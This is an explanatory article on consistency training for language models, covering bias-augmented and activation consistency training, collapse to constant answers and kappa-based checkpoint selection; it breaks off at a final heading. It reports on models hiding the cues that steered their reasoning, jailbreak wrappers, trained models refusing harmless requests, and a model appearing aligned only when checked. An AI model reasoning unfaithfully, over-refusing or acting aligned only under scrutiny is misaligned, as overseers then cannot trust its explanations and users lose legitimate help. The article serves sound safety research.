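# How models satisfy consistency training without becoming correct or transparent

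## What consistency training penalizes and how it is done

Consistency training is a family of methods that train a language model to behave the same way on inputs that should be treated the same. Developers use it because language models respond to features of a prompt that have no bearing on the right answer. Without needing an answer key, a developer compares what the model does with two versions of one question and trains it to reduce the difference.

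*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5. Asked a multiple-choice question about oil spills, the model wrote that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supports option A. When the prompt included a hint toward B, such as "I believe the answer is B", the model wrote instead that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients.

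The added hint is a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. The clean prompt is the question without the cue, and the cued prompt (some papers write "wrapped" or "biased") is the question with it. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when that view is wrong. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Verbalization means mentioning the cue anywhere in the response, including the chain of thought. It was rare in GPT-3.5. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue, and for most kinds of cue they found no mention of it. Someone reading the oil-spill reasoning would see a tidy argument for B and no sign that the cue had prompted it.

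Preferences can reverse in the same way. Developers often use a language model as a judge that picks the better of two responses, and its verdict can switch from X to Y when response Y is shown first instead of second. In tests by Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in 51% of such swaps. Wording can also change a model's choice. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every run when the scenarios were worded as gains, but in only 38% of runs when they were worded as losses. Complete reversals may be less common than these figures suggest. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that switching between gain and loss wording changed the category of a model's recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 cases, but directly reversed the recommendation in only 0.63%. Most of the changes were between "uncertain"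 and a definite answer.

### The general loss

Training pushes down a number called the loss. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the loss that these methods share as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a question, and τ₁ and τ₂ produce two versions of it. The function f extracts some feature of the model's behaviour, d measures how far apart the two results are, and 𝔼 averages over questions and versions. The designer has to make a choice about each symbol. In the oil-spill case, τ₁ leaves the question unchanged and τ₂ adds the hint.

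The choice of τ determines which differences should not matter. This is easy to decide for a change of punctuation but harder for an added sentence such as "I believe the answer is B", because pairing that sentence with the clean prompt treats the user's belief as carrying no information. The two versions can also be random samples from the same prompt, as in majority-vote rewards, where the model is rewarded for the answer that most of its samples give.

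Depending on the choice of f, consistency training can require agreement in the final letter, the probabilities over the options, the full text of the response, or the activations inside the network. A broad f also constrains things it was not meant to, such as length, tone and any remark about the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore compare only how often a chosen outcome occurs. They call this method rate matching consistency training (RMCT).

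The designer's choice of d determines how disagreement is measured and, in practice, which side of the comparison has to change. The target is called frozen if it comes from a fixed copy of the model from before this training, and live if it comes from the model being trained and so changes as the weights change.

The formula does not refer to the truth. The designer can account for it by restricting x to questions that the model already answers well, or by adding another term to the loss. Otherwise, training does not take truth into account, and as Africa and Mani write, "consistency is not the same as correctness".

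### Symmetric KL divergence between paraphrases

The simplest case is a pair of paraphrases, where there is no reason to trust the model's answer to one over its answer to the other. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. A radiologist should get the same answer whether they ask "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" or "Does this show a pneumothorax?" On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the model's answer flipped between paraphrases 14.6% of the time.

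Let p be the model's probabilities for yes and no under one wording, and q its probabilities under the other. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. It is lopsided, because swapping p and q gives a different number. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore average the two directions for the consistency part of their loss:

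$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}=\tfrac12\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

With only two possible answers, this loss reduces to half the product of the gap in the probability of "yes" and the gap in log-odds. In one of their cases, the model answered two versions of a question about the same image. For "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), the log-odds of "yes" were 8.75, a probability above 0.999. For "Is pleural fluid present?", they were −0.625, a probability of about 0.35. The loss for this pair is ½ × 0.65 × 9.375, or roughly 3.05, whether or not the patient has fluid around the lungs. Gradients flow through both answers, so training pulls each toward the other.

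### Bias-augmented consistency training

A cued prompt differs from a paraphrase in that one version plainly deserves more trust. Chua and colleagues built bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on that asymmetry, and theirs is the origin of the method. It runs in this order:

1. Put the clean prompt to the original model and record its response y, chain of thought included.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, pointing at one of the options.
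3. Fine-tune the model (continue its training on new examples) to produce y when it sees the cued prompt.

The loss is the ordinary one for fine-tuning on text. In the notation of Imran and colleagues, with π for the model's distribution over responses and θ₀ for its weights before training, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{cued}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

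The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, so each token of the clean response adds its own term to the loss. A token to which the model gives probability 0.99 adds about 0.01, and one at 0.5 adds 0.69. Averaged over many sampled responses, the loss equals the KL divergence from the original model's clean behaviour to the new model's cued behaviour, plus a constant that training cannot change. BCT is therefore similar to the paraphrase loss but works in one direction, holding the clean target fixed and training only the cued behaviour to match it.

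Africa and Mani use the name BCT for a slightly different procedure. They match the model's full probabilities at token positions that the two prompts share, instead of fine-tuning on sampled text. According to their appendix, they also recompute the clean side at every step, which would make it a live target. Their results are relevant to the original method but don't test the same loss.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 pairs in which the cue was a user's suggested answer. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue rather than opposed to it. Half of the pairs had a chain of thought. To preserve the model's general abilities, they added another 10,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following, also written by GPT-3.5.

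Their measure, the biased reasoning rate, is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. On tasks absent from training, this rate fell from 23% to 3% when the cue was a suggested answer, a reduction of 86%. A control model fine-tuned on its own clean responses to clean prompts reached 16%, so further training on its own text explains part of the drop but not most of it. On eight kinds of bias not included in training, the average rate fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control.

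This transfer is the better argument for the method, since nobody can list in advance every cue a model will meet. Chua and colleagues add that much of the faulty reasoning is hard to catch by reading it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses were biased but logically coherent. BCT reduced that share to 15.1% without anyone having to judge which arguments were sound.

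BCT did not transfer to the bias caused by the order of two responses. After training, the model still reversed its verdict in 49% of cases when the responses were swapped, compared with 51% before. Chua and colleagues suspect that BCT fails on this bias because the prompt contains no cue text that the model could learn to ignore.

Other groups have trained judges directly against order reversals. *J1* (2025) trains a judge with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score well. The judge earns a consistency reward of 1 only if it picks the correct response in both orders. *J4R* (2025) puts both orders of a pair in the same group when it computes an update, so training compares attempts at one order with attempts at the other. Both methods require knowing which response is better. A judge that always chose the first response would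 be wrong in one of the two orders, so it would not earn *J1*'s consistency reward. *ConsistRM* (2026) instead uses self-training for reward models, which score responses during other models' training. Its tests count a judgment as right only if it holds in both orders.

### Matching activations

BCT constrains what the model writes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison inside the network instead. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. These running totals are called the residual stream.

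The group at Google DeepMind first ran a test that involved no training. They recorded the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean prompt, then pasted it over the model's values while it processed the cued prompt. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time normally, 86% when they did this at every layer, and 65% when they did it at a single middle layer.

Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build the effect of that substitution into the weights. Its loss is

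$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{cued}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where h is the residual stream at token position t and layer ℓ. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", marks the clean activations as a frozen target. The average covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. If the cue stands before the question, that stretch can include the question itself; if the cue comes last, little remains to match. ACT never touches the tokens of the response. At the level of attention, the weights by which a model decides how much each token draws on earlier ones, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match the clean and cued patterns with the Jensen–Shannon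 divergence, another symmetric measure of distance between distributions.

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT both reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B but reached different solutions. During BCT, the activations on the two prompts moved further apart, and ACT barely lowered the BCT loss.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues also made the fullest case for consistency training as a practical tool. They ran both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model, with its extended reasoning switched off. For sycophancy, they added a user's preference for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and tested on MMLU.

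For jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies, they wrapped harmful instructions in role-play, adversarial text or long lists of innocent requests. They kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but fulfilled the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. This filter affects the result because it guarantees that every frozen target is a refusal, the behaviour the developers want.

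The table gives their figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The sycophancy and jailbreak columns come from separate training runs.

| Training | Avoids sycophancy | MMLU accuracy | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
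| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Responses from an older model | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Consistency training reduced sycophancy only modestly in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted the suggested answer 86% of the time. BCT added about three points, and the change under ACT was within the margin of error. The weaker Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve, and its rate rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and to 80.1% with ACT.

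The effect on jailbreaks is far larger. BCT cut the success rate of attacks on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, nearly all of which it had answered before. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this to how they selected the final model. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix it, but did not test that. The two sets of harmless requests are small, with 86 and 105 prompts. They consist of requests that look dangerous, so the figures overstate how often the model would refuse an ordinary user's requests.

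Irpan, Turner and colleagues also argue that consistency training avoids outdated training data. Developers usually correct sycophancy and jailbreaks by fine-tuning on a fixed set of good responses. That set becomes outdated when the guidelines behind it change, which they call specification staleness, or when the model that wrote it falls behind newer models, which they call capability staleness. In consistency training, the model writes its own targets shortly before training on them. In a post about the work, they add that a change in how the model handles clean prompts then carries over to the cued ones without anyone rewriting a dataset.

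The evidence on capability is mixed (last row of the table). In the sycophancy runs, the older responses came from GPT-3.5, and fine-tuning on them lowered MMLU accuracy to 66.4%. In the jailbreak runs, they came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation back, and the resulting model answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests than the BCT model did. Old targets seem to do serious damage when they are very old. The point about specifications follows from the procedure itself, provided that the developer regenerates the targets after each change to the specification, since they are frozen within a run. But a fresh target is only as good as the clean behaviour it copies. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that without their filter, the same procedure could have made a model consistently unsafe.

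Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, because optimizing a proxy can weaken its connection to the goal it stands for. In consistency training, the proxy is agreement across two prompts, and the goal is a model that answers correctly and shows what influenced its answer.

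## Why perfect consistency leaves the answer undetermined

A consistency objective reaches its minimum whenever the compared outputs match. Correct answers match because rewording a question does not change which answer is correct, but many sets of wrong answers also match. Which wrong answers remain after training depends largely on which inputs the designer pairs and whether the target can change.

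### Four behaviours and two kinds of pair

Take a model that judges whether statements are true, and let p(x) be the probability it gives to "yes, x is true". For a statement and its paraphrase, the two probabilities should be equal, and the squared difference between them measures the violation. The symmetric KL loss is zero in the same cases. For a statement and its negation, such as "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals", the probabilities should add up to one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, penalize departures from that rule with

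$$\big(p(x)+p(\text{not }x)-1\big)^2$$

The table applies both penalties to four imaginary models. The scores are derivations from the formulas, not experimental results.

| Behaviour | p(x) and p(not x) when x is true | Penalty on paraphrase pairs | Penalty on negation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% on everything | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
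| Exact inverse of the truth | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrase pairs cannot distinguish between any of the four models. Negation pairs identify the model that always says "yes", since it affirms both a statement and its denial. But a model that knows nothing and a model that is wrong about everything still score as well as the correct one.

Consistency also leaves preferences undetermined. Suppose a model compares responses A and B, and let r(A, B) be the probability that it picks A when A is listed first. Its preference stays the same when the order is swapped if r(A, B) + r(B, A) = 1, so the natural penalty has the same form as the one for negation. A model that always picks the first response gets a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0 for an indifferent model and for one that reliably prefers the worse response.

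Burns and colleagues call the 50% answer a degenerate solution and add a term to remove it, the square of the smaller of p(x) and p(not x). That term is 0.25 for the 50% model and 0 for a model that is certain of one side. It can't work without the consistency term, because a model that answers "no" to everything would also score 0. With both terms, the correct model and its inverse still score the same. To measure accuracy, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the two groups of statements "true" and "false" and reported the better result.

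### How many wrong answers remain

The inverse is only one of many wrong answer sets that pass. Burns and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model's weights stay fixed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give such a probe the lowest possible loss. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 according to any rule, and suppose the probe gives the "yes" version of question q the probability h(q) and the "no" version 1 − h(q). The consistency and confidence terms of the loss are then both zero.

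For n unrelated facts, 2ⁿ confident sets of answers have zero loss, and one of them is correct. With ten facts, there are 1,024 such sets. Adding paraphrases doesn't reduce the number as long as each answer stays the same across all wordings of its fact.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested which solution probes learn in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many probes trained with the negation loss had learned to detect the added word instead, some perfectly. In another test, the prompt described a reviewer named Alice as an expert and gave her opinion, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment.

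The negation loss could not exclude Alice's opinion as a cue because the same opinion appeared in both members of each pair. Pairs that kept the review and changed her opinion would have penalized a probe that followed it, so the choice of pairs determines which shortcuts remain available. Even those pairs would not have indicated whether the review was positive.

These experiments concern probes on fixed activations, and training a whole model could give different results. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that their theorems show that bad optima exist, not that training will find them. The result of training depends on the starting point, the optimizer and which features are most prominent in the activations. Training can work well when truth is prominent. Across five models, the probes of Burns and colleagues averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated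 answers. But Farquhar and colleagues report that a standard technique for finding the main direction of variation makes similar predictions without any consistency loss, so the consistency term may have contributed little to that accuracy.

More elaborate logical relations rule out more of the wrong solutions. Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions, which are statements joined by "and". A model that exactly inverts the truth labels "cats are mammals" false, but labels both "cats are reptiles" and "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" true. These labels are inconsistent because a conjunction with a false part cannot be true. The 50% model is also inconsistent if it assigns 50% to the contradiction "cats are mammals and cats are not mammals".

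A model can still pass by getting the simple facts backwards and combining them correctly. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, a 2024 paper, extends the penalty of Burns and colleagues to many related claims, each with several phrasings. A score near zero means that the model's probabilities are close to a valid probability distribution. This is a strong requirement, but a model could meet it while believing that whales are fish, as long as it also believed that they have gills and do not nurse their young. Logic can rule out contradictory sets of beliefs, but evidence is needed to tell which of the consistent sets is true.

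### Live and frozen targets

When both outputs in a pair are free to change, the choice of pairs determines which behaviours have zero loss. A frozen target fixes one of the outputs, which changes which behaviours have zero loss.

The symmetric KL loss for paraphrases trains each output toward the other. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.9 to one wording and 0.4 to another. The loss falls to zero if both probabilities move to 0.9, 0.4, or any other shared number. The loss doesn't tie that number to the question, so every question can end up with the same one. Sadanandan and Behzadan guarded against this by combining their consistency loss with an accuracy loss.

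If the training code recomputes the clean answer at each step and uses it as the target, the target can move even when the gradient is blocked on that side. Both sides use the same weights, so an update that changes the answer to the cued prompt can also change the answer to the clean one.

BCT has a frozen target. Its loss is, up to a constant, a KL divergence from the original model's behaviour on clean prompts, so the loss on each training question is lowest when the trained model reproduces that behaviour exactly. Giving one constant answer to every question can minimise the loss only if the original model already gave that answer to all of them.

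A small invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of this. The correct answers to three questions are yes, no and yes. On the clean prompts, the original model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so it is wrong about the third. The table shows the average loss of four possible trained models, each of which answers every question the same way with or without the cue. These numbers are also derived from the formulas.

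| Trained model | Loss with a live target | Loss with a frozen target |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers as the original on clean prompts | 0 | 0 |
| 50% on everything | 0 | 0.31 |
| "Yes" with 99% probability to everything | 0 | 2.38 |
| Correct answer with 99% probability | 0 | 1.46 |

Unlike the live target, the frozen target rules out both constant models. But it also gives the correct model a higher loss than the uninformed model. Nearly all of that loss comes from the third question, where the correct model rejects an answer to which the original model gave 90% probability. BCT therefore penalizes correcting the original model's errors, and the penalty grows with the original model's confidence in them.

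This argument describes only the minimum for the training questions, and a real run uses a finite sample of responses and may stop before reaching that minimum. The argument also depends on how the targets are sampled. Chua and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which draws each response in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Always taking the most likely response would make the target more confident than the model that produced it. The BCT loss does not include the trained model's outputs on clean prompts, so any change in those outputs is a side effect of the shared weights.

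Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training only makes existing good behaviours more robust and does not teach new ones. They contrast it with an earlier method for reducing sycophancy, which relies on correct labels and, unlike BCT and ACT, does not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

ACT also has a frozen target, and since different questions produce different activations, a constant internal state would not minimize its loss. But even perfect agreement inside the network may not fully determine the output. Irpan and colleagues treated their substitution test on Gemma 2 2B as a simulation of zero loss over the prompt. Even with activations replaced at every layer, the model was sometimes sycophantic. They suggest that some of the remaining failures were factual errors and that in others the model used the cue while writing its response, after the substitution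 had ended.

Repeating BCT in rounds, with the newest model generating the targets each time, loses part of the protection that frozen targets provide. The targets are fixed within each round, but the tenth round trains the model to match outputs from the ninth, and no term in the loss compares the result with the first model. Small changes in clean-prompt behaviour can then accumulate.

### The case for optimizing self-consistency

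In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency in general. Standard training scores each response separately, but a sycophantic response can look reasonable on its own. The fault appears only when it is compared with the response to a user who holds the opposite opinion. Pres and colleagues also attribute incomplete logical generalization and confident errors to this habit of judging single outputs, a habit the abstract describes as "permeating all aspects of the pipeline".

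They propose a function φ that scores a group of prompts and responses together:

$$\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})=\mathbb{1}\big[R(x_{1:n})\rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big]-1$$

R is a relation between the prompts, for example that they ask the same question but reveal different user preferences. S is the relation that should then hold between the responses, for example that they mean the same thing. The score is 0 if the responses satisfy the rule and −1 otherwise. Training maximizes the average score over responses sampled from the model.

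Changing R and S turns this into an objective for paraphrases, demographic bias, logical implication or a model's reports about itself, such as whether the reasons in its chain of thought predict its answer when the prompt changes. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two responses agree is much easier than writing the right response to every prompt, so existing language models could do much of the checking. They also consider the approach timely because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain, and relations between a model's outputs provide a training signal that often needs no outside answer key.

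Because φ scores sampled answers, its results for the four models differ slightly from those in the first table. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p to both wordings of a question. Two independent samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average score is −2p(1 − p). The 50% model now scores −0.5 and no longer passes. "Always yes" still scores a perfect 0 on paraphrases, and the exact inverse still scores 0 on both paraphrases and negations. Scoring samples also penalizes justified uncertainty. A model that is rightly 80% sure scores −0.32 and could improve its score by becoming certain of either answer.

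In one of the paper's own examples, the consistency rule scores correct answers below incorrect ones. Pres and colleagues imagine teaching a model that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" and require the opposite verdict on a contradictory claim, that the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period. Both claims are false: Taishō succeeded Meiji in 1912, and the Meiji era came after the feudal period. A correct model would answer "false" twice, which scores −1 under the rule as written, while accepting either claim and rejecting the other scores 0. A simple fix is to forbid only accepting both claims, which would allow the correct pair of answers but also the two pairs that accept one false claim.

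### How well the proposed remedies work

Pres and colleagues anticipate the problem of trivial solutions. They recommend optimizing consistency together with an ordinary objective based on ground-truth data or rewards. In its simplest form, training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big]$$

where 𝓛 is the ordinary objective, written so that higher is better, and λ sets the weight of consistency. They also describe what they call degenerate fixed points, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. Consistency training, they conclude, "should not operate in isolation". They envision either training for consistency jointly with objectives that reward helpful and specific responses, or applying it afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

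Correct labels are the best of these safeguards, and consistency reduces the number needed. Suppose a dataset covers 100 unrelated facts, each in 20 wordings. Without labels, 2¹⁰⁰ confident sets of answers are perfectly consistent. One correct label per fact leaves a single set, because consistency extends each label to the other 19 wordings. It does the same with wrong labels. If only 60 of the facts are labelled, 2⁴⁰ possibilities remain for the rest, and the developer has to hope that the model generalizes from the labelled facts.

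A reward for helpfulness and specificity is weaker. It works against evasive answers and the 50% model, but a confident falsehood can be as specific as the truth. Burns and colleagues started from the worry that a model trained on human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. Adding this reward to consistency training does nothing to rule out those errors.

Keeping the model close to its pretrained version acts as a softer frozen target, so, like BCT, it discourages collapse but also preserves confident mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the pretrained model already is. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theorem that self-improvement through coherence succeeds when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. The paper calls the optimization step unsupervised but the whole pipeline semi-supervised,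 since the information about the world comes from pretraining.

An earlier paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), similarly shows that a classifier can reach high accuracy by fitting machine-generated labels while staying consistent on neighbouring examples. The proof assumes "expansion", which roughly means that the examples within each true class connect smoothly to one another. Both results explain how consistency can improve accuracy in practice even though the loss does not use the true answers. But the improvement depends on facts about the data or the pretrained model, and these are hardest to check on questions the developer can't answer.

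The reply by Pres and colleagues therefore deals well enough with collapse, since either labels or an anchor to the original model should prevent it, but it does not settle what happens on unlabelled questions that the pretrained model gets wrong. The paper does not test how strong the safeguards would need to be, and it leaves open when consistency improves robustness and when it makes a model harmfully rigid. Pres and colleagues do not claim that models should be perfectly consistent. In one of their case studies, training a model to state how likely it is to be right, they note that the score needs an outside source of truth.

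Pres and colleagues are more tentative about transparency. If S compares only final answers, a response that mentions the cue and one that omits it receive the same score. Objectives that compare a model's explanations with its behaviour could in principle distinguish the two, and the researchers hope that a model trained this way might report its own deceptive intent. In an appendix, they concede that consistent behaviour or explanations do not by themselves guarantee honesty, and that people are easily persuaded by plausible rationales. A model that consistently tried to appear aligned whenever someone was checking could satisfy many of the same constraints.

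## Collapse onto one answer in paired-prompt training

When trained on paraphrases, the medical model MedGemma-4B collapsed onto a constant answer during its first pass through the training data.

### "Yes" to every X-ray

Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma with the symmetric KL loss alone. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, though they had expected it to converge on the correct answers as its responses to paraphrases became more alike. The gap in log-odds between paraphrases fell almost to zero, and accuracy fell to chance, which was 50% because exactly half of the 158 test questions have the answer "yes".

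The collapse did not require large changes to the network. Sadanandan and Behzadan kept the original weights fixed and trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Their adapters had about 0.1% as many parameters as the full model.

The formula suggests why a constant answer is so easy to reach. The pleural effusion pair has log-odds of 8.75 and −0.625 and a loss of about 3.05. If training adds 5 to both log-odds, the gap between them is still 9.375, so the model is as sensitive to the wording as before, but both probabilities are now above 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.06. A single shift toward "yes" can lower the loss on many questions at once, whereas treating two wordings alike requires changing how the network processes them. A shift toward "no" would also work, but for this pair it would have to be 13.1 to lower the loss as much. The direction of a collapse may therefore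 depend on which way the model already leans. In the real model, the log-odds gaps also shrank, which this simple shift would not cause.

### Adding the correct answers to the loss

To prevent the collapse, Sadanandan and Behzadan added a cross-entropy term, the standard penalty for giving a low probability to the correct answer. If y is that answer, and p and q are the model's probabilities under the two wordings, the combined loss is

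$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}+\lambda\big[-\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big]$$

With the accuracy term, giving the same answer to every question no longer minimizes the loss. On a balanced set of questions, the term averages 4.6 for a model that says "yes" to everything with 99% probability, because it is 9.2 on each question whose answer is "no". It averages 1.39 for a model that always gives each answer 50%, and 0.02 for one that gives the correct answer 99%.

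They set λ to 1 and trained for three epochs on 500 labelled pairs of paraphrases. The table gives the results on the original test set, MIMIC-CXR, and on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays not used in training.

| Test set | Model | Answers that flip | Mean gap in log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | Original | 14.6% | 1.63 | 84.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | Combined loss | 4.4% | 0.33 | 82.3% |
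| PadChest, 250 questions | Original | 13.6% | 1.08 | 66.4% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | Combined loss | 7.8% | 0.35 | 69.4% |

On MIMIC-CXR, flips fell from 23 to 7, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Correct answers fell from 133 to 130 out of 158. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe accuracy as stable, but a test with so few questions could easily miss a real loss. Treating the two results as independent samples, as their own significance test does, gives a 95% interval for the change in accuracy from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6. The three-point gain in accuracy on PadChest could also be chance. Flips fell less on PadChest than on MIMIC-CXR, and about one answer in 13 still changes with the wording.

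In preliminary runs, a larger λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, weakened the gain in consistency, and a smaller one risked partial collapse, although Sadanandan and Behzadan give no figures for either. They also tried adapters in early, middle and late layers. All three removed every flip on a validation set of 355 examples, but the middle-layer adapters left seven flips on the test set.

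The main results use the untrained model as the only baseline for the combined loss. They do not show how much the consistency (KL) term contributed, because the accuracy term already rewards the model for giving the same correct answer to both wordings. Training on the same 500 labelled pairs without the KL term would have separated the two effects.

The experiment covers only one model and yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. More fundamentally, the combined loss requires labels, so a developer who has none needs another way to notice a collapse.

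### Swarm distillation and Fleiss' kappa

In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) faced this problem with T0, an earlier language model. For each task, they had between 4 and 15 prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. They repeatedly picked two prompts and trained the model to bring its answer to one closer to its answer to the other. They called the method swarm distillation because every prompt served as both teacher and student. They blocked the gradient through the teacher prompt's answer, but that answer came from the model being trained, so the target could still change during training.

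Zhou and colleagues recognized that their loss is lowest when the model has collapsed, so they could not use it to decide when to stop training. They trained only LoRA adapters, which made collapse less likely in their early experiments, but on some datasets the model still learned well for a while and then collapsed. They needed a label-free way to choose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training.

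They chose Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters, and treated each prompt as a rater:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},\qquad \bar P_e=\sum_j q_j^2$$

Here P̄ is the observed agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer to a question. qⱼ is the share of all answers that are j, and P̄ₑ is the agreement expected if each prompt's answers were random draws from that overall mix.

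The table works this out for invented models that each answer 100 yes-or-no questions in four wordings. When a model answers "yes" to three wordings and "no" to one, three of the six pairs of answers agree, so the question contributes 0.5 to P̄.

| Model's answers | P̄ | P̄ₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions all "yes", 40 all "no", 20 split three to one, half in each direction | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
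| The same model with every answer reversed | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 96 questions all "yes", 4 split three to one for "yes" | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| "Yes" to everything | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The nearly constant model has higher observed agreement than the varied one, but its kappa is about zero, while the varied model's is 0.80. When 99% of answers are "yes", two prompts would agree 98% of the time by chance, and kappa counts only agreement above that level. If a model collapses completely, the formula divides zero by zero, so the software needs a rule for that case. In practice, Zhou and colleagues always saw kappa fall steadily as a model collapsed, and they kept the checkpoint from just before it began to fall.

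Swarm distillation with this rule improved accuracy on 9 of 11 datasets for the 3-billion-parameter version of T0. The largest gain was on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 64.6% to 75.2%. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. This can happen because reversing every answer leaves kappa unchanged, as the second row of the table shows. Kappa detects answers that ignore the question, but not wrong answers that vary with the question.

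Kappa can also fall when a model improves. It dropped from 0.221 to 0.145 on ANLI R1, a harder test of the same kind as RTE, while accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4%. When Zhou and colleagues instead chose checkpoints by their accuracy on labelled examples, the trained model beat the original on all 11 datasets, including WSC, so every run had produced a good checkpoint that selection by kappa sometimes missed.

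Kappa also cannot distinguish a collapsed model from an accurate one when most questions have the same correct answer, as with scans from a screening programme in which almost everyone is healthy. If "yes" is correct for all 100 questions in the table, the nearly constant model answers correctly 99% of the time, but its kappa is still −0.01.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

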